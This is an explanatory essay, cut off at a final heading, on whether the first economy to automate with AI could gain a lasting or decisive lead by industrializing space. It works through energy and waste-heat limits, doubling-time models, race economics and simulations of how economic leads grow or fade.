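# Could the first economy to automate escape Earth's resource limits by industrializing space?

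## The proposal and the quantities behind it

Space industrialization means building mines, factories, power stations and computers beyond Earth, and running them on the material and sunlight available there. Very little of this exists yet. People have launched satellites, probes and a few space stations, but they built almost all of that hardware on Earth. Interest in going further used to come mostly from engineers and space enthusiasts, but some now comes from people who study the economics of AI.

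If AI systems and robots could do nearly all the work that people do, including making more robots, an economy could expand without waiting for a new generation of workers. It would still need energy, land for its machines and metals to make them from, and Earth has only so much of each. The proposal is that the first economy to reach this stage could keep growing by building industry in space before anyone else does. The two questions are whether this would work and whether arriving first would increase that economy's share of world output or only preserve it. From here on, the "leader" is the country, bloc or company that first automates most of its economy with AI and robots, and a "rival" is any other that could also build industry in space.

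Workers matter so much today because a firm that keeps adding machines without adding people ends up with idle machines. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2024) published as *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman said that once machines no longer need workers, industry can keep making more factories, robots and chips until it is limited by something it cannot make, such as sunlight or the planet's capacity to lose heat. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that land was the bottleneck for most of history, that labour became the bottleneck with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI may change the bottleneck again.

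Growth then depends on how fast equipment can reproduce itself, according to the physicist Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The usual measure is the doubling time, the time an industry takes to build as much productive equipment as it already has. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives Binder's headline estimate for an automated economy on Earth as roughly a year. Lead time is how long after the leader a rival starts the same growth process. If both follow the same exponential path without interruption, the leader's industry stays ahead by a factor of 2 raised to the power (lead time ÷ doubling time). With a lead of two years and a doubling time of one year, that factor is 4. With the same lead and a doubling time of one month, it is 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

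### Sunlight and present energy use

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in every direction. By the time this light reaches Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The fraction that Earth intercepts is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,370 km / 299,000,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or a little under half a billionth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use the same fraction (Smith works at the rocket company Blue Origin, which has an interest in the subject). Multiplying it by the Sun's output gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

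World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Nachtrieb and Smith use 633 exajoules a year. An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules and a year has about 31.6 million seconds, so their figure equals 2.0 × 10¹³ watts, or 20 terawatts.

| Quantity | Watts | Multiple of present use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
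| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 60 | 6 |
| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,600 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion | 44 |

The 8,600-fold increase would require perfect collectors across the whole sunlit face of the planet. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, put the possible gain from solar power on Earth at around 3,000-fold. The Sun's total output is about 2.2 billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so 31 of the 44 doublings between present energy use and that total would have to come from beyond Earth. Capturing a sizeable part of that output would require a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested a similar idea in 1960. A swarm is more practical than a solid shell around a star,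 which would be unstable.

Energy use is an imperfect measure of output, though. Davidson and colleagues estimate that current chipmaking methods could yield chips that do about 200 times as much computation per joule. The gain could be a million times or more near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. An economy on a fixed power supply could therefore keep growing in value for quite a while, even if it could not keep adding smelters. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), think it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits would block AI-driven explosive growth this century, because the world is so far from them. Their claim is about whether such growth can start, and it leaves open where the growth would stop, which is what matters to the case for space.

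Materials look like a looser constraint than energy or heat. Industry has used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, carbon, aluminium and silicon, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) ask how this consequence of thermodynamics constrains life on a planet whose technology keeps growing exponentially. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The amount of heat added depends heavily on the energy source. A solar farm in a desert uses sunlight that the ground would mostly have absorbed anyway, so it adds heat mainly to the extent that the panels are darker than the sand. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels add new heat to Earth's energy balance.

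Earth reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight and absorbs the other 70%, which is 0.7 × 1.7 × 10¹⁷, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. One percent of that is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times the 20 terawatts humans use now. Spread over Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, it is 2.4 watts per square metre, compared with about 0.04 for present energy use. Six doublings of energy use are therefore enough to turn a negligible amount of heat into a noticeable one. Since the power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, 1% more heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of one percent. For Earth that is roughly 0.7 °C, before feedbacks such as extra water vapour add to the warming.

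The warming becomes severe soon after that. Forethought estimates that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the planet would reach the boiling point of water at about 22,000 times present energy use. The practical limit must be far lower, since it depends on how much warming people will tolerate.

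Heat also rules out large-scale delivery of solar energy from orbit, one of the more popular proposed uses of space. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes schemes to collect this energy and deliver it to electricity systems on the ground. These may be sensible at modest scale, but sunlight that would otherwise have missed Earth adds heat once it arrives, just as fusion does. A leader trying to escape the heat limit would have to use most of the energy in space and bring something other than energy back to Earth.

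### What is up there, and the price of reaching it

A panel facing the Sun at Earth's distance receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, and in a well-chosen orbit it does so almost continuously. A good site on the ground averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night, by Binder's figures, so the same panel collects roughly seven times as much energy in orbit. Lunar soil is largely oxygen, silicon, iron, aluminium and other metals bound in minerals. Some asteroids hold water or metal.

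Space also has unlimited room for waste heat, but shedding that heat takes equipment. With no air or water to carry heat away, a machine in space has to radiate it. At 27 °C a radiator gives off at most about 460 watts per square metre from each face, so one gigawatt of computing would need more than a square kilometre of two-sided panel. This matters for orbital data centres, which are satellites or groups of satellites that run AI chips on solar power. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of them. Nachtrieb and Smith report that companies expect "free radiative cooling" in orbit. The cold is free, but the radiators are expensive, and the World Economic Forum counts cooling among the central problems, along with maintenance and hardware replacement.

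Equipment also has to reach space. An object stays in orbit by moving sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as it falls. In low orbit that takes about 7.8 kilometres per second, or 30 megajoules of kinetic energy per kilogram, which is about a dollar's worth of household electricity. Launch costs far more than that because a rocket has to lift its own propellant and because, for most of the space age, operators threw the rocket away after one flight. The standard measure is launch cost per kilogram, the price of a flight divided by the mass it delivers. For example, if a flight costs $60 million and carries 20 tonnes, the launch cost is $3,000 per kilogram, so launching a one-tonne machine costs $3 million on top of the price of the machine. Landing it on the Moon costs more because propellant for the onward journey displaces cargo.

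Leaving the Moon takes less than a twentieth of the energy per kilogram that leaving Earth does. The proposal's central idea is therefore to send up a small first load of equipment, called a seed factory, which would build the rest from materials it finds.

### Five premises

The proposal depends on five separate claims.

1. Industry in space can largely copy itself. A seed factory has to make most of its own parts from local material. The fraction it can make, by mass, is its closure, and the remainder, computer chips for example, must come from Earth. At 90% closure each kilogram from Earth supports ten kilograms of new industry; at 99% it supports a hundred. At low closure, industry in space is an expensive branch office of industry on Earth.

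2. The leader gets there first by a margin that matters. Doublings are the measure here. If equipment on the Moon takes five years to copy itself, a two-year lead leaves the leader with only about a third more of it than its rival.

3. Output in space is useful to its owner. Energy cannot come down in bulk, for the reason above, but information can. Wiblin and Harris give the example of AI researchers running on chips in orbit and sending drug designs back to Earth. Military power might be another use. Without some such use, the leader would own an economy that is huge on paper and of little help to it at home.

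4. Rivals cannot catch up or take a proportional share. Forethought suggests that an early leader could put solar farms across space, or the high seas, and so establish a presence that latecomers would find hard to challenge. Against this, the solar system is very large, and a rival who arrives second may simply set up somewhere else. Rivals can also copy machines that someone else had to invent.

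5. Neither law nor force stops it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any state to claim outer space or a celestial body as its own, though it is a further question what that means for a factory that merely sits there and digs. Rivals who see the plan coming might also attack it, and in its early stages it would consist of a few launch sites and a small amount of hardware.

If the five claims were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, there would be about a 17% chance that all five were true. But they are not independent. A short doubling time widens the leader's margin and makes it harder to catch up, so evidence of fast copying would make other claims more likely too. It would also give everyone left behind more to lose, which could make them more tempted to use force.

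### Two conclusions

People who accept some version of the proposal can still disagree about whether industrializing space would make an existing lead permanent or create dominance that was not there before. Tom Davidson draws this distinction in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he labels speculative.

Under proportional capture, each power takes a share of space resources equal to its share of the economy. A leader with 60% of world output would still have 60% of a vastly larger total, and its rivals would be vastly richer too. Its lead may become more durable, though, because a lead based on better technology tends to fade as others learn the technology, while one based on holding most of the sunlight need not. Under winner-takes-all capture, the same modest economic lead would bring nearly all the space resources. Since those far exceed everything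 on Earth, a leader that took 95% of them would soon have about 95% of the total.

That second outcome could give a power what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Proportional capture cannot give that advantage to a power that does not already have it.

Creating dominance also requires much more than preserving a lead. To create dominance, the leader has to keep its rivals below their proportional share, whereas to preserve a lead it can let them have that share as long as they never gain on it afterwards. But preserving a lead only fixes the position the leader holds when the expansion begins, so a leader with 30% of world output would permanently remain in the minority.

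## Economic theory: does arriving first change anyone's share?

Davidson calls the economic case for going to space the Grabbing New Resources Argument. In his account for Forethought, a country first gains a temporary lead in technology, output or military strength. Space technology then becomes good enough to harvest the Sun's energy on a large scale. The country uses its lead to take those resources before others can, and ends up with more than 99.9% of them. After that, it no longer needs better technology than anyone else.

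It is doubtful that the leading country could take everything. Rivals have good reason to hold it to a proportional share, since they can foresee that a country with everything could dominate them completely. Davidson suggests that the leader might still take everything if it could credibly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, or if arriving first gave it some advantage. He calls winner-takes-all capture plausible but leaves open whether it or proportional capture would occur.

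Proportional capture leaves shares of output unchanged at first, but it can still hurt rivals in the long run. A leader that owns 30% of Earth's land, energy and minerals, and whose technology gets 21 times as much out of each unit as anyone else's, produces 90% of world output (0.3 × 21 = 6.3, against 0.7 for everybody else). If it captures nothing in space, its share drifts back to 30% once the others catch up technically. If it takes 90% of the solar system while it still produces 90% of output, it keeps about 90% even after they catch up, three times the share it would otherwise have had.

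### A two-party model

Some simple algebra shows when capture would be proportional and when it would not. Suppose the leader starts building in space at time zero with an amount of equipment A. A rival starts later, after a lead time L, with an amount B. Both double their equipment every T years, and both draw on one common pool of sunlight and material until it runs out. At any time t after the rival has started,

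leader = A × 2^(t/T)

rival = B × 2^((t − L)/T)

Dividing one by the other makes t disappear. With s = A/B, the ratio of starting sizes,

leader ÷ rival = s × 2^(L/T)

leader's share = s × 2^(L/T) / (1 + s × 2^(L/T))

Because the ratio stays the same from the day the rival starts, the size of the pool doesn't affect the shares, provided the rival starts before the pool runs out. A bigger solar system would give both parties more, in the same proportion.

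| Lead and doubling time | Leader starts with 25% (s = 1/3) | Leader starts with 50% (s = 1) | Leader starts with 60% (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| One-year lead, T = 5 years | 28% | 53% | 63% |
| One-year lead, T = 1 year | 40% | 67% | 75% |
| One-year lead, T = 3 months | 84% | 94% | 96% |
| One-year lead, T = 1 month | 99.93% | 99.98% | 99.98% |

The top row shows proportional capture. Winner-takes-all capture needs no special mechanism here, only a lead that lasts several doubling times. From an equal start, the leader needs a lead of 3.2 doubling times to reach a 90% share and 6.6 to reach 99%. Binder estimates that an automated economy on Earth would double once a year. If industry in space doubled at that pace, the leader would need a lead of more than three years to reach 90%. A leader that starts with 30% would need a lead of about 1.2 doubling times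 to pass one half.

Davidson's Forethought post works through a similar example, in which a company has $1 trillion of factories and robots and nine months before its competitors catch up in AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with 2⁹ × $1 trillion, or $512 trillion, which is more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. If its capital doubles once a year instead, it ends with $1.7 trillion. Davidson would bet against monthly doubling immediately after AI matches human workers, although he later added that it looks more plausible if AI has first rapidly improved itself.

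The starting ratio s compares the parties' investments in space, not the sizes of their economies. A leader with 60% of world output that spends 2% of it on space invests as much as a rival with 40% that spends 3%. Proportional capture therefore assumes that every party spends the same fraction of its output on space.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The most fragile assumption is that both parties double at the same rate. Latecomers who can study the leader's machines may well build better ones. Suppose the leader's industry doubles every 12 months, and the rival's starts a year later at the same size but doubles every 11. The rival catches up 12 years after the leader starts. If the pool is large enough for 31 doublings of the original equipment, it runs out after about 29 years, and the rival then holds roughly three quarters of it. So shortening the doubling time by one month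 more than cancels a one-year head start, provided the pool lasts longer than 12 years.

The formula also assumes that the pool stays open to both. If the leader fills it before the rival starts, the rival gets nothing. With monthly doubling, 31 doublings take two years and seven months, and the leader could occupy the best places well before then. A space governance researcher who posts as JordanStone expects early industry to create lasting inequalities of this sort, including in physical access to asteroids, propellant depots and the lunar poles. Arriving first would not permanently secure sunlight, however, because collectors closer to the Sun can shade those farther out. A latecomer whose collectors tolerate more heat could build inside the leader's orbit and intercept the light first.

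Finally, the growth rate might not be constant. Davidson's other argument in the Forethought post is that automated economies may grow faster as they get larger, because they can invest output in more AI and robot workers, which produce more output. He illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's initial output and k is a constant. Under this equation, the larger economy's share rises even if it has no lead time. If the leader starts with 60% of the two economies' combined output, it has 86% by the time its own output has grown tenfold, because the rival's has grown only 2.5-fold. When the leader's output has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

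That is a large effect to get from s = 1.5, and Davidson himself points out that trade is a problem for it. Countries that trade with each other grow as one unit, so a leader with 25% of world output faces a combined 75%. To outgrow the rest, it needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Such an alliance could also split, because once 51% of the world has outgrown the other 49%, a majority within the 51% could outgrow the rest of the alliance. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single national government could forbid the split.

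If this faster-than-exponential growth happens on Earth, space may hardly matter to the outcome. In an exchange with JordanStone, Davidson guessed that Earth has enough room for growth to produce a decisive strategic advantage before anyone needs to leave. Stone was open to that but thought an early start in space might still help later, once growth on Earth slows.

### What a late start costs

JordanStone has also studied the race in more detail. He reproduced a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which a Dyson swarm powers the mining of Mercury for material to build more of the swarm, and then tried variants with asteroids, closer orbits and faster construction. He has not released his version, partly because he worries about spreading the idea that swarms are easier to build than people thought, so others can check his figures for consistency but cannot rerun the model.

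In his scenario, the first mover launches solar collectors that power the production of more collectors. Its collector area grows to about 80 times the original in four years and about 150 times in five, so a rival who starts four or five years late must invest about 80 or 150 times as much to catch up. If the first mover spent $500 million, a rival four years behind would need $40 billion.

In the two-party model, the catch-up factor is 2^(L/T). A factor of 80 after four years implies a doubling time of 7.6 months, and a factor of 150 after five years implies 8.3 months. The doubling times differ because growth slows. At the earlier pace, the first mover would have reached about 240 times its initial area by year five. A slowdown like this helps the rival, who is still in the fast early phase after the leader has left it, so the 80-fold gap on the day the rival enters may shrink.

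Stone also finds that a small head start leaves the first mover with about five times as much energy as its rival near the end of construction, after about 36 years. A fivefold lead requires a head start of about 2.3 doubling times, since 2 to the power 2.3 is about five. In the Armstrong and Sandberg plan, 99% of the material moves in the last four years of 31, which implies a doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, the head start would be about 17 months. The leader would have 83% of the energy, leaving 17% for its rival.

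Stone describes the five years that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for building a collector as essentially the doubling time, which does not fit these numbers. If the doubling time were five years, a rival four years late would need only 1.7 times the investment, not 80 times. Construction time and doubling time probably differ because a collector can take five years to build and then supply energy for many more. The 80-fold figure depends on a doubling time of seven or eight months.

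An 80-fold increase would raise the price of catching up from $500 million to $40 billion, which a large state could find in a single year's budget. The price would take about seven years to go from $500 million to $1 trillion at a steady doubling time of 7.6 months, or 11 months at a doubling time of one month. Until then, a rival with a big economy on Earth can pay to catch up if it can build and launch the equipment quickly enough.

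### Would a rival wait?

All of these calculations treat the lead time as given, but a rival able to start would have little reason to wait a year. Machines that can copy themselves in space could presumably do so on Earth too, and everyone who had them would use them as fast as possible. When an economy doubles every month or two, waiting a year is like a present-day country deciding not to grow for generations. On this view, there will be no long lag between capable powers, and the top row of the table is the relevant one.

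JordanStone replies that capable powers may choose differently. A country that trails badly on Earth could put its effort into space early and overtake the leader there. He thinks this could work if the country already had mining and manufacturing equipment in space, or if its rivals were too busy competing for survival to spare resources. The country might also make an investment so large that nobody else would accept the cost, or build up slowly and quietly until it was too late to stop. Secrecy is hard to believe at any useful scale, but the general point seems right. The first economy to automate need not be the first to industrialize space, and in this scenario the country that arrives first takes share from the leader on Earth.

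Economists have a theory of when people will claim a resource that goes to whoever takes it first. Yoram Barzel worked it out for inventions in 1968, and David Haddock applied it to the law of first possession in 1986. Suppose a claim costs $100 billion to establish and yields an income that grows by 5% a year, and the interest rate is 10%. An owner with no competitors would wait until the income reached $10 billion a year, because before then waiting saves more in interest than it loses in income. At that point the claim is worth 10 / (0.10 − 0.05) = $200 billion, which leaves a profit of $100 billion.

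In an open race nobody can wait that long, because someone will move as soon as the claim is worth what it costs. That happens when the income reaches $5 billion a year, about 14 years sooner. The claim is then worth only the $100 billion the winner spent to get it, which leaves no profit. Terry Anderson and Peter Hill made this argument in 1990 about homesteading in the American West, where settlers could get free land only by living on and farming it, so they moved there before farming was profitable.

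Racing destroys less of the value when one competitor has lower costs than the other. If the rival would have to spend $150 billion on the same claim, it will not move until the income reaches $7.5 billion, so the leader can wait until just before then and keep $50 billion. If the rival's cost is $200 billion or more, the leader can wait for the ideal date. A leader with much cheaper rockets and robots would therefore lose little to the race, while two evenly matched powers could lose the claim's entire value.

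This theory assumes that the winner gets the entire claim, so we can't use it to test whether space works that way. We can use it to make a rough estimate of the lead time. If each party starts when space becomes profitable for it, a rival with twice the leader's costs starts after the income from space has doubled once more. If industry in space doubles at the same rate and both parties start at the same size, the leader's industry ends up twice as large as the rival's, which gives it a 67% share. To get near 99% on commercial motives alone, the leader would need either an enormous cost advantage or an industry that grows much faster than the income from space. Governments may not wait for a commercial return. If they care mainly about their position relative to each other, they would start even earlier than Barzel's racers and accept losses.

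### Could rivals buy the technology?

A rival does not have to invent the machines either. Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing of the objections he considers in the Forethought post. American AI companies would earn the most by combining their systems with factories and workers all over the world. Their AI might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots with German machines, and those robots would then build the next generation there. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue and perhaps lose the customers to Chinese competitors.

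Seed factories make it even harder for a leader to stay ahead. Someone who buys a phone or a drug has to come back for the next one, but a buyer with one working seed factory and a supply of the parts it can't make can use it to build more factories, so the leader's head start ends on the day of delivery.

The case against relying on purchases is mostly about speed. If only the leader has the most advanced AI, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a product apart and work out how to make it. If the leader's industry advances a hundred times as fast as industry does now, the product would be obsolete by then. Leaks would also become rarer, since few human employees would know anything worth stealing. And a leader that wants the asteroids has no reason to sell the equipment for reaching them. It could sell its second-best technology and keep the best for itself.

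That argument is strong if the rival has only human engineers, but much weaker if the rival has its own AI, even somewhat inferior AI, or can rent the leader's. Copying starts from a working example, so AI should speed it up at least as much as it speeds up invention. Rivals may also hold things the leader needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, so it could demand a large part of the profits or sell to the runner-up instead.

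The answer depends mostly on how far behind the rival's AI is and how many sellers there are. A single company or government can refuse to sell, but several competing companies probably cannot, because each earns the full price of its own sale while the loss of the lead falls on all of them. If sales and copying cut the lag to six months, a leader that started equal to its rival ends with a 59% share when industry doubles yearly and a 98% share when it doubles monthly.

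### When leads grow and when they fade

In the two-party model, the ratio between leader and rival never changes once both have started. Real leads tend to move one way or the other. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AI fades and when it feeds on itself. The model has two economies and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their computing hardware. All the gaps are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of zero means parity. Leaving out the hardware limit and the initial head start, the core of it is

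change in technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × deployment gap

The two λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative value means the gap closes, for instance through imitation, and a positive λₓ means better AI helps its owner improve AI faster. β measures how much a country learns from using AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI leads to wider use. If both λs are negative, the lead still grows whenever βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both λs are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9. βρ is then 0.81 and λₓλ_z is only 0.04, so the lead grows explosively even though each gap would close by itself. In another, where AI progress stalls, βρ is 0.005 and λₓλ_z is 0.0625, and the two economies return to parity.

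Even a slowly closing gap matters over the time that building in space might take. At a λ of −0.14, a logarithmic gap halves in about five years. If the leader's industry in space began 16 times as large as its rival's and the gap closed at that rate, the leader's share of the two would fall from 94% to 80% after five years and to 67% after ten.

Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The two economies converged in about a fifth of the runs, and the length of the head start barely changed this fraction. A longer head start did make extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and in 62% with a two-year one. When investment responded slowly, the figures were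 39% and 58%. In the remaining runs, the leader was pulling away but was on average only about 30% richer by year 20.

These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. The simulation draws λₓ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so AI progress feeds on itself in five eighths of the runs, and those runs account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own improvement should expect far fewer such gaps. The finding about head starts is more useful because it holds across the whole range of assumptions. Whether a lead lasts depends mainly on the feedback, and how early the leader began affects only the lead's size.

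Late resistance fails for the same reason. Sytsma let the follower act once the leader was five times as rich, using measures such as tight controls on advanced chips and supply chains. When AI progress fed on itself, the strongest version of these measures prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. When AI progress did not feed on itself, the same measures worked in 93% of such runs, but there were only about 80 of them.

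The RAND model has no physical limits on growth, such as land, sunlight or waste heat, so a leader can reach a hundred times the follower's income, or 99% of their combined income, without leaving Earth. If the model included such limits, the leader would reach them first and slow down while the follower kept growing. Moving into space would then help the leader most if it was still far ahead when it ran out of room on Earth, and much less if its rivals had already caught up.

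## Growth estimates: how soon would Earth's limits bind?

To judge how much an early lead in space would matter, we need to know how far an automated economy can grow on Earth and how quickly. One country could dominate the others long before anyone needs the asteroids if Earth has room for an economy thousands of times larger than today's. But if the economy reaches Earth's limits within a few years, most growth will still lie ahead when expansion into space begins, and a lead at that point could matter a great deal.

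### Room to grow

Davidson and colleagues expect solar power on Earth to raise energy capture 3,000-fold, or 11.6 doublings. They estimate that solar power in space could raise it about a billionfold more, or roughly another 30 doublings. Capturing the Sun's whole output would actually raise it about six billionfold beyond the Earth-based level, which adds nearly three doublings to their estimate.

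The figure for Earth is close to a physical maximum. Three thousand times present energy use is 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Ordinary solar panels would deliver much less. Covering all of Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land with panels would produce 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 300 times present use, assuming an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and 20% efficiency. Most of that land would presumably be needed for other uses.

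| Ceiling | Increase over present energy use | Doublings | Time if doubling takes a year | Time if doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 30-fold | 4.9 | 4.9 years | 5 months |
| New heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 60-fold | 5.9 | 5.9 years | 6 months |
| Solar panels on all land | 300-fold | 8.2 | 8.2 years | 8 months |
| Upper estimate for solar power on Earth | 3,000-fold | 11.6 | 11.6 years | 12 months |
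| Further growth in space | a billionfold | 29.9 | 30 years | 2.5 years |

The ceilings on Earth differ by a factor of 100, but that is only seven doublings. The doubling time matters more.

### How fast an economy can copy itself

The most detailed estimate of the doubling time comes from Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarizes the method. The method uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers the electricity, ore and machining that smelters use. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the approach in the 1930s, and military planners later used it to study how fast American industry could rearm.

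An imaginary economy with a single industry shows how to get a growth rate from such a table. Suppose $100 worth of machines turns out $90 worth of goods a year. The industry uses $20 of that as materials and another $10 to replace machines that wear out. If it turns the remaining $60 into new machines, its stock grows at a rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months. With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

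x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry, Ax is the materials they use up, Dx is the replacement of worn-out equipment, B is the equipment needed per dollar of output, and g is the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it.

Binder's equation replaces human labour with robots and computer chips, which the economy must also make. A $30,000 robot that does $30 worth of work an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, so even a tenfold increase in its cost barely affects the result. After allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.59 a year (doubling every 14 months) if plants run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and 0.95 (doubling every 9 months) if they never stop. If people consume half of all output, he expects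 a doubling time of about 20 months.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing old equipment.

Those rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. At present it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* models the shift, using energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy takes longer, because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of equipment. If people reinvest half of output and new equipment takes half a year to enter service, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't speed this up, since the industries that make machines can't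 expand any faster. If the economy then doubled every year, it would take about 16 years in total to grow 3,000-fold.

Even that may be too quick. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Because the 3,000-fold ceiling is on solar power, this slower rate is the right one to use until solar equipment gets cheaper. At that rate, the economy would reach the ceiling in about 26 years.

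### Cheaper factories and faster panels

Solar equipment would probably get cheaper, as would most other things. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, Binder asks how an economy with cheap labour and scarce equipment would choose among existing production methods. Robots need no offices or driver's cabs. If the economy will be a billion times larger in 30 years, building machines to last that long is wasteful, so flimsier ones make more sense. Some old methods would also return, because a 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne. According to the historical US tables, the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then.

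Binder's central estimate with these changes is a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about removing offices and other things only human workers need, and less confident about how flimsy machines can be. He hasn't recalculated how quickly the new mix of methods would use up raw materials.

The fourth part of the series covers energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. A payback time of one year limits growth to a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year, or a doubling every eight months. Today's solar panels take about a year, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. With help from the AI model Claude, Binder sketches a panel made of thin plastic film and built to last only one year. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, its payback time is about ten days. Once he accounts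 for delays and the energy needed to build the factories, the system could double every 16 days at best.

That limit applies only to the energy supply, and it is based on a design that exists only on paper. The film depends on a type of solar cell that nobody makes at close to this scale. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they might hold growth back more than energy would. A doubling time of one month for the whole economy is therefore close to the fastest that solar power would allow, not a middle estimate.

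Raw materials matter less at first. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so it could become several times as expensive without slowing growth much. The main concern is copper, whose average ore grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to mine ore containing about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, and Binder's estimates for metals stop there. It is much less certain that materials would allow the next eight doublings.

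### Would growth keep accelerating?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had already estimated about a year using simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). American manufacturers own about $2 worth of equipment for every $1 of value they add in a year, so the equipment takes roughly two years to produce its own value. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut this to a year or less. Their second calculation starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Accounting for the construction of new robot factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering lowers it to about one.

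The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank him for suggesting the first of these calculations. They also give the initial doubling time as "on the order of a year" in one place and as a few years in another.

They think AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, even before robots take over. In their estimate, more productive workers double output, better-run firms triple it, and office workers who move into manual jobs double it again. This seems optimistic, because extra workers need machines, and a shortage of machines is what delays the first doubling in Binder's model.

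The larger disagreement with Binder's basic calculation is about how the growth rate changes over time. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, and if robots cost half as much to build, they can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the record of other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the whole economy learned at this pace,
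starting with a doubling time of one year, it would grow 3,000-fold in 5.6 years with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings in the economy's size. It would take about eight years if the growth rate doubled after every five, and about two years if it doubled after every one.

Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, and they calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ of them. That leaves room for 30 doublings on Earth, which their learning curves imply would cut the doubling time to a few hours. They don't take this literally and suggest a limit of days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Expansion into the solar system, as Binder describes it, couldn't keep up with doubling times of hours or even a few days. Forethought also warns that factories and infrastructure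 might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

### Weak links

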